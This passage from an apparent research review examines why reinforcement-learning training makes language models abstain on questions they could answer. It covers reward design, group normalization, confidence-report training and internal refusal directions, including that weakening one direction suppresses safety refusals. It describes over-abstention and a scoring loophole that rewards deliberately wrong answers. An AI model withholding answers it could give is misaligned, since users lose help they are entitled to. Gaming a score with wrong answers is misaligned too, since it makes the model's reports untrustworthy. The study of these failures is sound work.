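| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| From scratch | 0.10 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| From scratch | 0.20 | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| After warm-up | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| After warm-up | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| After warm-up | 0.40 | 46.9% | 33.8% |
| After warm-up | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% |

With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, it always abstained. The same model learned to get 49% right when trained without that reward, so always abstaining earned it about a tenth of the score it could have reached.

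The group calculation suggests how this happened. An abstention scores above the group's average only when the reward for abstaining exceeds the fraction of answered rollouts that are correct. With a reward of 0.05 and 16 rollouts, this requires a group with no correct answers. But in such a group, a smaller reward doesn't reduce the advantage. One abstention among 15 wrong answers gets an advantage of √15, about 3.87, whether the reward is 0.05 or 0.5.

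Groups of this kind were probably common early in training. Before an untrained agent can earn a reward by answering, it has to write a useful query, read the results, search again for the next fact and combine what it found. To abstain, it only has to write a phrase that the prompt supplies. The paper calls the result "lazy refusal". If the agent learns to stop before it learns to search, this is hard to reverse, because it no longer samples the searches that could have led to correct answers and so doesn't get better at searching.

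The researchers had already removed training questions that were answered correctly in all or none of the test rollouts, because such questions give no advantage. The collapse therefore happened on questions that were answered correctly in some test rollouts but not others.

The warm-up improves the agent's searching before the agent learns to abstain. When about half of the answers are correct, most groups contain several correct ones, and a reward of 0.20 for abstaining is usually below the group's average reward. The agent then learns to abstain mainly on questions it rarely gets right. Its selective accuracy rose from 55.9% without a reward for abstaining to 64.9% with a reward of 0.20. But because the warm-up both raised accuracy and made abstention very rare, the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from better searching and how much from fewer early abstentions.

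### Matching the reward to the question

*To Answer or to Abstain* also proposes a method, AWA-RL, that replaces the fixed reward with one that varies by question. Before the main training, a checkpoint that doesn't abstain attempts each question, which gives an estimate p of the success rate. The basic reward for abstaining is then

R = 1 − p^γ

where γ, between 0 and 1, is a "courage" factor. Take a question with a success rate of 25%. With γ = 1, abstaining pays 0.75, three times what answering earns on average. With γ = 0.2 it pays 0.24, slightly less than answering. Estimates below 5% count as 5%, so that a very hard question doesn't push the reward all the way to 1.

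AWA-RL also compares the abstention rate in each batch with the rate that the estimates imply. The reward for abstaining falls towards −1 if the agent abstains too often and rises towards 1 if it abstains too rarely. The method smooths this adjustment over several steps because the abstention rate fluctuates from batch to batch.

With γ = 0.2, the agent trained from scratch ended with 45.9% correct and 24.6% abstentions. No from-scratch run with AWA-RL abstained on more than 40% of the test questions. The same model, starting with the same tendency to abstain, collapsed under a fixed reward of 0.05 but not under a reward that fell as abstention rose, so the starting probability alone didn't determine whether it collapsed. After the warm-up, γ = 0.2 gave 52.9% correct, 19.2% abstentions and a selective accuracy of 66.2%. Abstention rates in training settled within 20 to 30 of the 90 steps.

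The adjustment can only work while some rollouts still answer. If all 16 rollouts in a group abstain, their advantages are zero whether each abstention earns −1 or +1. AWA-RL therefore has to take effect before the agent abstains every time, because it can't reverse that behavior afterward.

Pan and colleagues also vary the reward by question, but they estimate difficulty from the group itself. They argue that an abstention should score 1 − 2p instead of always 0, where p is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that answered. The score is +1 when every answer is wrong and −1 when every answer is right.

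They point out that putting it straight into the reward weakens the signal from a rare correct answer on just the kind of question where such an answer is most valuable. In the group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, p is 1/7 and the abstention scores 0.71 instead of 0. That raises the group's average, so the correct answer's advantage falls from 2.33 to 1.90, while the abstention's rises from 0.90 to 1.55. In their test, this version lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points compared with the ternary reward.

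TIAR calculates the ordinary ternary advantages, then adds 1 − 2p to those of abstentions only. The correct answer keeps its advantage of 2.33, and the abstention gets 1.61. The arithmetic is sound, but the measured benefit is small. TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, on a score combining how often the model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are warranted. It had higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

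TIAR also conflicts with the diagnosis in *KARL*. In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, p is zero, and TIAR raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65. This strengthens the push towards abstention in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse. Twenty training steps are too few to tell whether this would cause trouble later.

### When the samples contain no abstentions

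If abstention grows because the model samples it, a model that almost never samples it should hardly learn it. The KARL run that lost abstention in Stage I fits this prediction, but three other cases fit it less well.

In one set of runs, the search-agent researchers mixed unanswerable questions into the training data and rewarded abstention only on those. Agents trained from scratch abstained on 6%, 29% and 52% of the test questions when 10%, 20% and 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. Agents that had gone through the warm-up abstained on 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%. The paper concludes that the warmed-up agents ignored the unanswerable questions.

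However, the test questions all had answers, so a low abstention rate doesn't by itself show a failure. An agent that had learned to abstain only on unanswerable questions would have the same low rate. The warmed-up agents' selective accuracy is better evidence of a problem. It rose only from 54.5% to 56.7%, so they had not learned to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong.

The warm-up had not made abstention impossible either, since the same warmed-up agent reached a 24% abstention rate with a fixed reward of 0.20. Each training step used 256 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 rollouts, so an agent that abstained only once in a thousand rollouts would still produce about four abstentions per step. With the fixed reward, an abstention is reinforced on any question where correct answers are rare enough. When training uses unanswerable questions instead, an abstention is reinforced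 only on the 10% to 30% of questions where the developer has marked it as correct, and on the rest it scores no better than a wrong answer. The learning signal therefore depends as much on how often abstentions fall on questions where they are reinforced as on how often the agent abstains.

*Mem-π* tests this more directly because it deliberately changed the starting probability of abstaining, which here means giving the agent no hint for a task such as managing an online shop. The system abstained on about 71% of the easiest web tasks and 13% of the hardest, so its abstentions do not indicate a lack of knowledge. The training problem is similar, though, because once the system has learned from examples to write hints, an ordinary group of rollouts may contain no abstentions to compare with the hints.

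To deal with this, the researchers added one forced abstention to every group of four rollouts. Without it, the agent's success rate on the web tasks was 38.3% instead of 43.1%. They also gave the tokens for "generate" and "abstain" the same initial representation, so that each started with a probability of about 50%. Abstention on the web tasks then settled at 34%, compared with roughly 21% when its initial probability was near zero.

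If the run that started near zero also had a forced abstention in every group, a lack of sampled abstentions can't explain its slow climb. GRPO's clipping rule may have contributed. In *Mem-π*, the clipping limit was a 20% relative increase in an answer's probability per update. An abstention that starts at 50% can rise to 60% before reaching this limit, while one that starts at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%.

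Developers can also use supervised examples to make an initially rare abstention more likely. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, trained Llama models to behave as if they had forgotten a subject, such as the writer Stephen King. They call the intended response a refusal, but its wording comes from "I don't know" templates. An ordinary model rarely gives that response to a question it can answer, so nearly all of its rollouts get the same low reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on written examples before starting reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the model also declined similar questions that it should have answered. They then used reinforcement learning on questions that included ones about people such as J.K. Rowling to narrow the behaviour.

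### What the starting probability explains

The starting probability of abstention depends on the prompt as well as the model. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a two-sentence instruction permitting abstention markedly changes when a reasoning model abstains, even though it contains no facts or hints about the task. Che and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 91% of a set of questions within its ability, but only 51% once it had the option to abstain. Many of the runs in which models quickly learned to abstain, including those of Shi and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, used prompts that invited "I don't know", so those models had abstentions to reinforce from the first step.

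A modest starting rate of abstention seems to be enough for training to increase it. The model that Liang and colleagues trained without a supervised stage still went from abstaining on 9% of unanswerable questions to 65%. If every question had the average starting rate, 39% of their groups of five sampled answers would have contained at least one abstention at the start.

The starting probability of abstaining is a poorer guide to the final abstention rate. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, abstention under the ternary reward rose from 32.5% to 83.0% for Qwen and from 6.0% to 53.6% for Llama. Qwen started and finished higher, but it could also correctly answer fewer of the questions, which would have favoured abstention from any starting point. The search agent trained from scratch could finish anywhere between 2% and 99.9%, depending on the reward.

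There is also an objection to using sampling frequency to explain why abstention outpaces knowledge. Before training, Llama answered 39% of the NaturalQuestions test correctly and abstained on only 6%, yet under the ternary reward, abstention rose and accuracy fell.

The averages are misleading here because they combine very different questions. When the model almost always answers a question correctly, its accuracy has little room to improve. When it almost never does, most groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Accuracy can improve quickly only on the questions in between, where groups contain both correct and wrong answers. The binary reward did raise Llama's accuracy on the whole test by 18 points. Abstention can increase on every question the model usually gets wrong, as long as it appears in the samples, and the same few words work for all of them.

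## Why one abstention decision spreads across all questions

A model can respond "I don't know" to any question, so when training reinforces an abstention on one question, the update can make abstention more likely on thousands of others, including questions the model answers well. Reinforcing one person's correct birthday does little to help the model give anyone else's. Most of the questions in a batch can therefore reinforce abstention, but the model learns each fact mainly from the question that asks for it.

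### How an update on one question changes others

All of a model's responses come from the same parameters, so an update can change its behaviour on questions outside the batch. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the size of this effect. At each point in a response, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called features, and an output layer turns the features into a score for every possible next token. Suppose the model samples a token on question A and the response earns a reward r. One part of the resulting change in the scores on question B is

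η · r · ⟨φ_A, φ_B⟩ · (e − π)

Here η is the learning rate, and φ_A and φ_B are the features for the two questions. Their inner product ⟨φ_A, φ_B⟩ is large when they point in similar directions. The list e has a 1 for the sampled token and 0s elsewhere, and π holds the model's token probabilities on question A. If r and the inner product are both positive, this part of the change raises the sampled token more than any other, whatever question B is. Another part comes from changes to the features themselves and can differ more between questions.

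Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between features from different examples. This is 1 when two features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, although some pairs in the Qwen model were as low as 0.04.

Suppose 63 of the 64 questions in a batch favour starting the response with the "I" of "I don't know", and one favours starting with an answer. If all the pushes are equally strong, all the features are equally long and every similarity is 0.6, the 63 questions together push the remaining one towards "I" about 38 times as strongly as it pushes itself towards an answer. Reinforced answers don't add up like this, because training on one question makes "July" more likely, training on another makes "Paris" more likely, and neither helps with the other.

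This calculation leaves out the part of the update that can affect questions differently, so it overstates the effect. Tomihari also didn't study abstention. In the experiments, GRPO training on general instructions made Pythia-2.8B steadily more certain of the first token of its responses. That is consistent with the update having a shared effect across prompts, but a model can also become more certain by favouring a different first token on each prompt.

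A shared update can do harm when two questions call for opposite changes. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how an update can raise the chance of success on some prompts and lower it on others. It measures this conflict by comparing the directions in which the prompts would move the parameters. With a reward for abstaining, easy questions favour answering and hard ones favour abstaining, so the result depends on which group has the stronger effect on the update.

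### A worked example with easy and hard questions

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −4.5 and an abstention 0. Half of the questions are easy, and the model has a 90% chance of answering each of them correctly. The other half are hard, and its chance on each is 20%. Answering earns an average of +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. Chow's threshold is 0.82 here, so the model should answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones, for an average of about 0.23 points per question.

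Suppose a single shared bias sets the probability of answering every question. Always answering earns an average of (0.45 − 3.4) / 2, or about −1.48 points. Training therefore lowers the bias, and the model answers fewer questions of both kinds, easy and hard. It ends with nearly zero points, which is better than where it started but worse than if it had answered only the easy half.

The penalty for an error is so much larger than the reward for a correct answer that the average reward for answering becomes negative once about 12% of the questions are hard. If the penalty were only 1, answering would earn an average of +0.8 on an easy question and −0.6 on a hard one. The average for an even mixture would then be +0.1, and the shared bias would rise until the model answered everything.

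### The gate model

Che and colleagues turn this example into a theory. In their model, a gate decides whether to answer. The gate has a value v, and the probability of answering is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

A gate value of 2 gives an 88% chance of answering, 0 gives 50% and −5 gives 0.7%. During training, the model samples "answer" or "abstain" with these probabilities, and a KL penalty with coefficient β helps keep the gate near its starting value v₀.

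If each question has its own gate, the gate changes at the rate

dv/dt = p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where m is the expected score from answering that question. The gate stops moving at v = v₀ + m/β. With v₀ = 2 and β = 0.04, this is about 13 for an easy question in the example and −83 for a hard one. The model then answers nearly every easy question and almost no hard ones, as Chow's rule recommends. Che and colleagues prove that separate gates reach the right decision in this way, apart from questions very close to the threshold. The reward and the KL penalty are the same as in the runs that collapse, so neither causes the collapse by itself.

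With one gate for all questions, m becomes the average score from answering, −1.475 before rounding. The factor p(1 − p) now matters much more, because it multiplies both the push from the reward and the pull of the KL penalty, and it shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. The table shows both for the example, with β = 0.04.

| Probability of answering | p(1 − p) | Push from the reward | Pull of the KL penalty |
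|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.105 | −0.155 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.369 | +0.020 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.0146 | +0.0026 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −0.00015 | +0.00004 |

The KL penalty's pull here is much weaker when the probability of answering is 0.01% than when it is 50%, although developers often expect the pull to strengthen as a model moves away from its starting point. The pull does grow relative to the reward's, but the two balance only when the probability of answering is below 10⁻¹⁵, and reaching that point would take far longer than any practical run.

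The penalty weakens because it averages over responses from the model in training, which has almost stopped answering. Reversing the divergence to average over the reference model's responses would keep the penalty strong, but in this example the answer rate would still fall to about 2.4% before the forces balanced. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varied choices, weakens in the same way as the usual KL penalty.

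#### The 1/t law

The same factor determines how the collapse looks on a training curve. When p is small, p(1 − p) is close to p. Ignoring the KL penalty, the shared gate moves at −1.475p, and the probability of answering changes at

dp/dt = −1.475p²

The solution is p = 1 / (1/p₀ + 1.475t), where p₀ is the initial probability and t is training time. The average reward is −1.475p, which approaches −1/t. A developer would see the reward rise quickly and then level off just below zero, as in a successful run, while the model stops answering.

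Che and colleagues prove a version of this law for a gate that can partly separate easy questions from hard ones. The gate converts an internal signal of how likely the model is to be right into a number between 0 and 1, multiplies that number by an adjustable weight and adds a shared bias. The collapse still follows 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. In their simulations, the curves for KL coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.01 nearly coincide.

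This gate can recover because its weight keeps growing, which slowly shifts its remaining answers towards questions worth answering. In one simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the average reward rose above zero after about 11,500 units of training time. A deployed model that always picks the more probable option would have started answering again only at about 33,000 units. With either a weaker or a stronger internal signal, such a model would still not have started answering again by 10 million.

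The result depends on the limit of 0 to 1. When Che and colleagues removed it, the gate recovered by about 10,000 units and reached the best possible score. They justify the limit by noting that common ways of expressing confidence have one, but an ordinary language model's choice of first token need not. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover a typical model that uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and what to say.

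### How group normalization replaces the penalty

The calculations so far use the reward directly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can change the effective size of the penalty. If one response in a group of eight gives an answer and the other seven abstain, that answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of how large the penalty for an error is.

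With a penalty of 4.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain. But after normalization, a lone answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The expected advantage is 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65, or about +1.06, so GRPO pushes the model towards answering. When answers are rare, training behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 0.5. Che and colleagues conclude that normalization encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being correct, which a penalty of 4.5 should discourage.

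This is a problem for developers who want to use the penalty to set a model's caution. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in homework help and 100 in medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right, but if the model rarely answers, GRPO would push it to give any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

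Normalization can also stop a collapse before the model abstains on every question. In the example with easy and hard questions, the average chance of being right is 55%. When answers are rare, the effective penalty of 1 makes the average update positive, so the shared bias rises again. With groups of eight, the bias settles at a level where the model answers about one question in five. The model still answers easy and hard questions at the same rate, so it hasn't learned when to abstain.

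When groups contain several answers, the penalty still matters, and normalization speeds up the collapse, so the average reward approaches zero as 1/t² instead of 1/t. The pattern changes when the model answers about once per group. Che and colleagues tested this by training only a small gate on features from Qwen2.5-1.5B, with answers they had already graded. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the pattern changed fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted factor of four.

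Runs with full models give mixed evidence on how much the reward for abstaining matters. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* reports separate GRPO runs that varied this reward, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Raising the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 sharply reduced the share of questions Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered. Raising it further to 0 made little difference, although in theory this moves the confidence threshold for answering from 5% to 50%. The model may have already been answering too few questions for the share to fall much further, but that can't be the whole explanation, because coverage also hardly changed on TriviaQA, where the model still answered about 73% of questions.

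Wei and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer with retrieved documents. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining led to abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34%. A developer therefore can't assume that the reward will produce the threshold theory predicts, and has to measure coverage after training.

### Collapse on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues also fine-tuned full language models. They grouped questions from TriviaQA and PopQA by how often the model got them right. Hard questions, with success rates of 15% to 35%, made up 80% of the training mixture, and the rest had success rates of at least 90%. With a penalty of 4.5 for each wrong answer and typical success rates of 25% and 95% for the two groups, a model that always answered would lose about 2.4 points per question on average.

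The model had to start each response with one of two tokens, one to answer and one to abstain, and choosing to abstain ended the response. This let the researchers read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so group normalization could not have caused the result.

In three training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B with different random seeds, the median probability of answering across 500 easy questions outside the training data fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002.

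The model stopped answering questions it could still answer correctly. When it was forced to answer each question 256 times at several points in training, 94% to 97% of its answers were correct on average. At step 10, between 486 and 498 of the 500 questions, depending on the seed, still had success rates above the 82% threshold by a statistically significant margin.

To test whether the hard questions caused this, a control run kept the same questions, KL penalty and random numbers but set the reward advantages on the hard questions to zero. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement for all three seeds. This is strong evidence that abstention spread from the hard questions to the easy ones, because the control did not change how the easy questions were rewarded.

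By the end of the original runs, the training signal had disappeared. On a fixed set of test questions, the size of the reward gradient, which measures how strongly the reward would change the parameters, was zero. The gradient from the KL penalty on the gate was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run at the same step, the reward gradient was 108.

#### A late recovery in the larger model

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B already abstained on about half of the questions it could answer. In a single run, its median probability of answering the easy questions fell sharply by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. In the control run, the same probability rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.

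Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the collapsed model began answering again. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer. This resembles the recovery in the simulations, where the gate slowly learns which questions are worth answering. But this was only one run, so it isn't clear whether a 7B model reliably recovers or whether the 1.5B model would have recovered with more training.

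The rise in abstention took at most ten steps, but the model needed thousands to learn which questions to answer. A developer who stopped at step 5,000 would have had a model that almost never answered.

### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, its estimated chance of being right. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and withholds any answer whose confidence falls below it.

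The training score has a part for the answer and a part for the confidence report:

score = α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on correctness. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. The expected score is highest when the reported confidence c equals q, the true chance of being right, and its gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c). If the model reports 90% confidence on a question it gets right 20% of the time, the gradient is −1.4. The gradient shrinks only as c approaches q, so abstaining cannot make the training signal disappear.

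A score for confidence alone would reward deliberately wrong answers. A model that has a 20% chance of being right and honestly reports 20% confidence scores 0.84 on average, but it would score 1 if it deliberately answered wrongly every time and reported zero confidence. With α = 2, the honest strategy averages 1.24 and the deliberately wrong one still scores 1. Che and colleagues prove that α must be greater than 1 to guarantee that better accuracy always raises the score.

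The score for reported confidence must also vary below the threshold. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.75, the researchers gave every report below it the same score. The report then settled at 0.7499 because lowering it further would not have changed the score.

They trained the same language models on the same mixture with α = 2, but read the confidence from a small trained layer attached to each model instead of from its words. The figures below compare the start of training with step 8,000.

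| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three runs | 47% to 78–81% | 43% to 69% | 0.27 to 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run | 42% to 98% | ended at 94% | ended at 0.05 |

Coverage and accuracy rose together, whereas training the model to choose abstention had driven coverage almost to zero. The 1.5B model's coverage was low at first because the added layer underestimated the model's accuracy. The layer would initially have withheld more than half of the answers to questions the model got right over 90% of the time. By the end of training it still withheld about a fifth of them, so the method avoided the collapse in coverage, but its decisions were still not ideal.

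*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tests a related method, TAPS, on ordinary question sets. TAPS trains a model only for accuracy, then fits a separate confidence estimator and withholds the least certain answers. At the same coverage, the error rate among its answers averaged 1.5 points lower than that of models trained with the ternary reward, and TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, while TAPS had a slightly higher error rate on the other two models.

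The more dependable benefit of confidence reports is that a developer can change the confidence threshold after training to make the same model more or less cautious. A model that has learned to abstain gives no answer to recover if the developer later wants the system to answer more questions.

### Why some models don't collapse

In their language-model runs, Che and colleagues used one model family, short factual questions, and mixtures chosen so that always answering would lose points. They also gave the model a specific first token for abstaining. Most models abstain in ordinary sentences, sometimes after written reasoning, so the decision to answer may depend on many tokens instead of one.

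These choices make the cause of the collapse clear, but they say little about how often it happens elsewhere. One collapse without a designated token is the KARL researchers' ternary run with batches of 64, in which abstention reached 100%. The models in *TruthRL* kept answering. Che and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't contradict their theory:

- *TruthRL* used a penalty of 1, so replacing the designed penalty with 1 changed nothing.
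- Always answering may have earned points on its training questions, especially with retrieved documents to read.
- A rising reward in a run of normal length doesn't rule out a collapse, because the reward also rises while a model stops answering.

The point about documents fits the results. The models that Wei and colleagues trained to answer everything got more than half of the test questions right with documents, but fewer than half from memory. At a penalty of 1, always answering would therefore have earned points with documents. If the training questions were similar, it would have lost points from memory, yet the ternary-reward models still answered 34% to 55% of the test questions. The point about rising rewards doesn't explain this either, because these percentages directly measure how often the models answered.

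The grader may matter for the same reason. A strict grading rule marks some correct answers as wrong, which lowers the average score from answering and could make it negative. That may be why Wei and colleagues' model abstained on almost every question when a fixed rule graded its answers.

The ternary-reward runs in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* provide a clearer test. In these runs, models could write "I don't know" as an ordinary answer. The reported figures imply that, before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could correctly answer about 20% of PopQA questions and 33% of those in NaturalQuestions. Always answering would therefore have lost an average of about 0.61 and 0.34 points per question. After roughly 310 and 620 training steps, the model still answered 20% of PopQA questions and 51% of those in NaturalQuestions.

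The model also abstained selectively. On PopQA, 71% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with about 20% if it had answered every question before training. A bias toward abstaining that applied equally to all questions would have lowered coverage without raising accuracy on the questions the model still answered. So the model in these runs could already separate many of the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and the pressure to abstain spread only partially across questions.

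## How small a change abstention requires

To start saying "I don't know", a model doesn't have to learn anything about the questions. Researchers who study safety training often call its effects shallow, and shallowness is a natural explanation for the speed of abstention too. But the word covers three separate claims:

- Few output tokens: training changes the probabilities of a handful of tokens, usually at the start of a response, and leaves the rest alone.
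- Few internal directions or neurons: a small part of the network's internal state controls whether the model declines.
- A small distance from the starting model: the trained model's response probabilities, or its parameters, stay close to where they began.

A change can be small in one sense without being small in the others. Switching the first token from "July" to "I" changes only one token, but if the model almost never began with "I" before, its response probabilities have changed a lot.

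Most of the evidence is about refusals of harmful requests. Models usually learned these refusals from written examples or from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so each finding needs checking before it is used to explain abstention learned through reinforcement.

### Few output tokens

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a response. Even a base model without safety training tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore fail when something other than the model determines how the response starts.

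Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, the divergence between the safety-trained model and its base was about 1.8 at the first tokens and 0.5 at later ones. They attribute the difference to gradient concentration. An early token affects the prediction of every token after it, so the parameters behind it receive a learning signal from many positions, while a late token contributes only its own signal. This is plausible, but the divergence figures compare finished models, so they don't measure the signal's strength during training. The argument would also apply to any training text, including factual text.

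Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a theorem. They assume that, beyond some position in a training response, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. They call this autoregressive consistency. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty has little left to teach it, and the gradient of the token probabilities at that position is smaller than

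C · √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the parameters affect the scores behind the probabilities. With ε = 0.01 this is 0.14C. Lyu and colleagues then show that each training step leaves the late tokens nearly as predictable as before, so the next step also changes them very little.

Lyu and colleagues' measurements only loosely fit the theorem's assumption. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response, and measured the probability that two Llama base models gave each token. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 50%. Lyu and colleagues call this a "soft" version of consistency, since a refusal can continue in many equivalent wordings. But the bound uses the factor √(2ε) in place of a quantity that never exceeds 0.5, so it is informative only when the model gives the next token a probability above 87.5%. At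 50%, the model still learns late tokens, but more slowly. In supervised training, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is 1 minus the token's probability, which is 0.9 for a token at 10% and 0.5 for one at 50%. The theorem also requires a learning rate small enough to limit how far the parameters can move over the whole run.

#### Which tokens a reward can reach

The theorem covers supervised and preference training on fixed texts. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a result that applies to reinforcement learning. Let h be the expected final score given the tokens so far, including the one at position t. The average gradient from position t is

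Cov(h, ∇ log p)

where p is the probability of the token at that position and the covariance runs over the tokens the model could have chosen there. If every choice leads to the same expected score, the covariance is zero. Tokens that come after the score is settled therefore contribute nothing to the average gradient.

Young's proof is about harm scores, but it applies to any bounded score that depends on the response, including a reward for abstaining. Suppose a model starts with "I" on 10% of its attempts at a birthday question and always finishes with "don't know". Otherwise it gives a month, which is right 20% of the time, and then a day, which is right half the time if the month was. Under the ternary reward, the expected score is 0 after "I" and −1 after a wrong month, and later tokens don't change either. The expected score is also 0 after the right month, but the final score is +1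 if the day is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the month and the day are one token each, the first token accounts for 53% of the variance in the reward and the day for 47%. The first token alone is enough for the model to learn to abstain, but learning the date also requires a signal about the day, which the model gets in only 18% of rollouts.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a single update also changes the probabilities of "don't" and "know". These changes cancel on average because all continuations after "I" earn the same reward.

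The token that determines whether a model abstains need not be the first in its response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learned to assess a request before deciding. The changes from training were spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. A reasoning model that works on a question before abstaining may well change similarly.

Abstaining takes only a few tokens, which helps explain why models learn it faster than skills such as multi-step search, where the reward depends on a long series of choices. Length explains less for short factual answers, since "Paris" is one token and "I don't know" is several. For one-word facts, abstention's advantage is that the same response works for many questions. Early tokens also carry much of the signal in preference training, where *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that the differences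 between preferred and rejected responses are often concentrated near the start.

### Few internal directions or neurons

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. A direction is a fixed pattern across these numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. They found it by comparing a model's average internal state on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. Weakening this direction suppressed refusals, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless requests.

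Later work suggests that the controlling part is even smaller. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that discarding 90% to 99% of the numbers in such a direction preserves most of its effect. Other studies trace safety behaviour to a few dozen attention heads, or to about 5% of the network's neurons. If abstention has a similar control, training could change the model's behaviour on every question by shifting one quantity.

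Later work has qualified the finding that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several directions that each influence refusal while barely affecting one another, though those found later in the search had less influence. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work that identifies separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

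#### Directions for incomplete and impossible requests

The evidence closest to abstention comes from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They use "refusal" for any response that declines, and derived directions from 11 sets of requests. Some were harmful, but others were incomplete, impossible to determine or beyond the model's abilities, which are grounds for abstention. The directions differed clearly, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs nearly at right angles.

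Joad and colleagues then pushed three models along each direction and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They had chosen the requests so that, without any push, each model declined exactly half of each kind. The table gives the percentages declined after the push, with harmful requests first.

| Source of the direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |
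| Indeterminate requests | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Unsupported requests | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Safety | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 93 / 98 |

Pushing the models along nearly any of the directions made them decline more requests of every kind, without making them better at choosing which to decline. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which had almost no net effect. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the safety directions produced warnings about harm.

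Removing the safety direction mostly stopped models from refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported, or that treated the model as human. So abstention appears to share some, but not all, of its mechanism with safety refusal. An internal direction that increases declining on all kinds of requests is also consistent with the way abstention can spread from hard questions to easy ones. However, Joad and colleagues changed the internal state of finished models directly, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning increases abstention in the same way.

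#### The training method matters

The way a model learns to decline affects how concentrated the control of that behavior is across its layers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of fine-tuning three base models to refuse harmful requests: plain written examples, examples with reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle or later layers after training with plain examples or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning examples.

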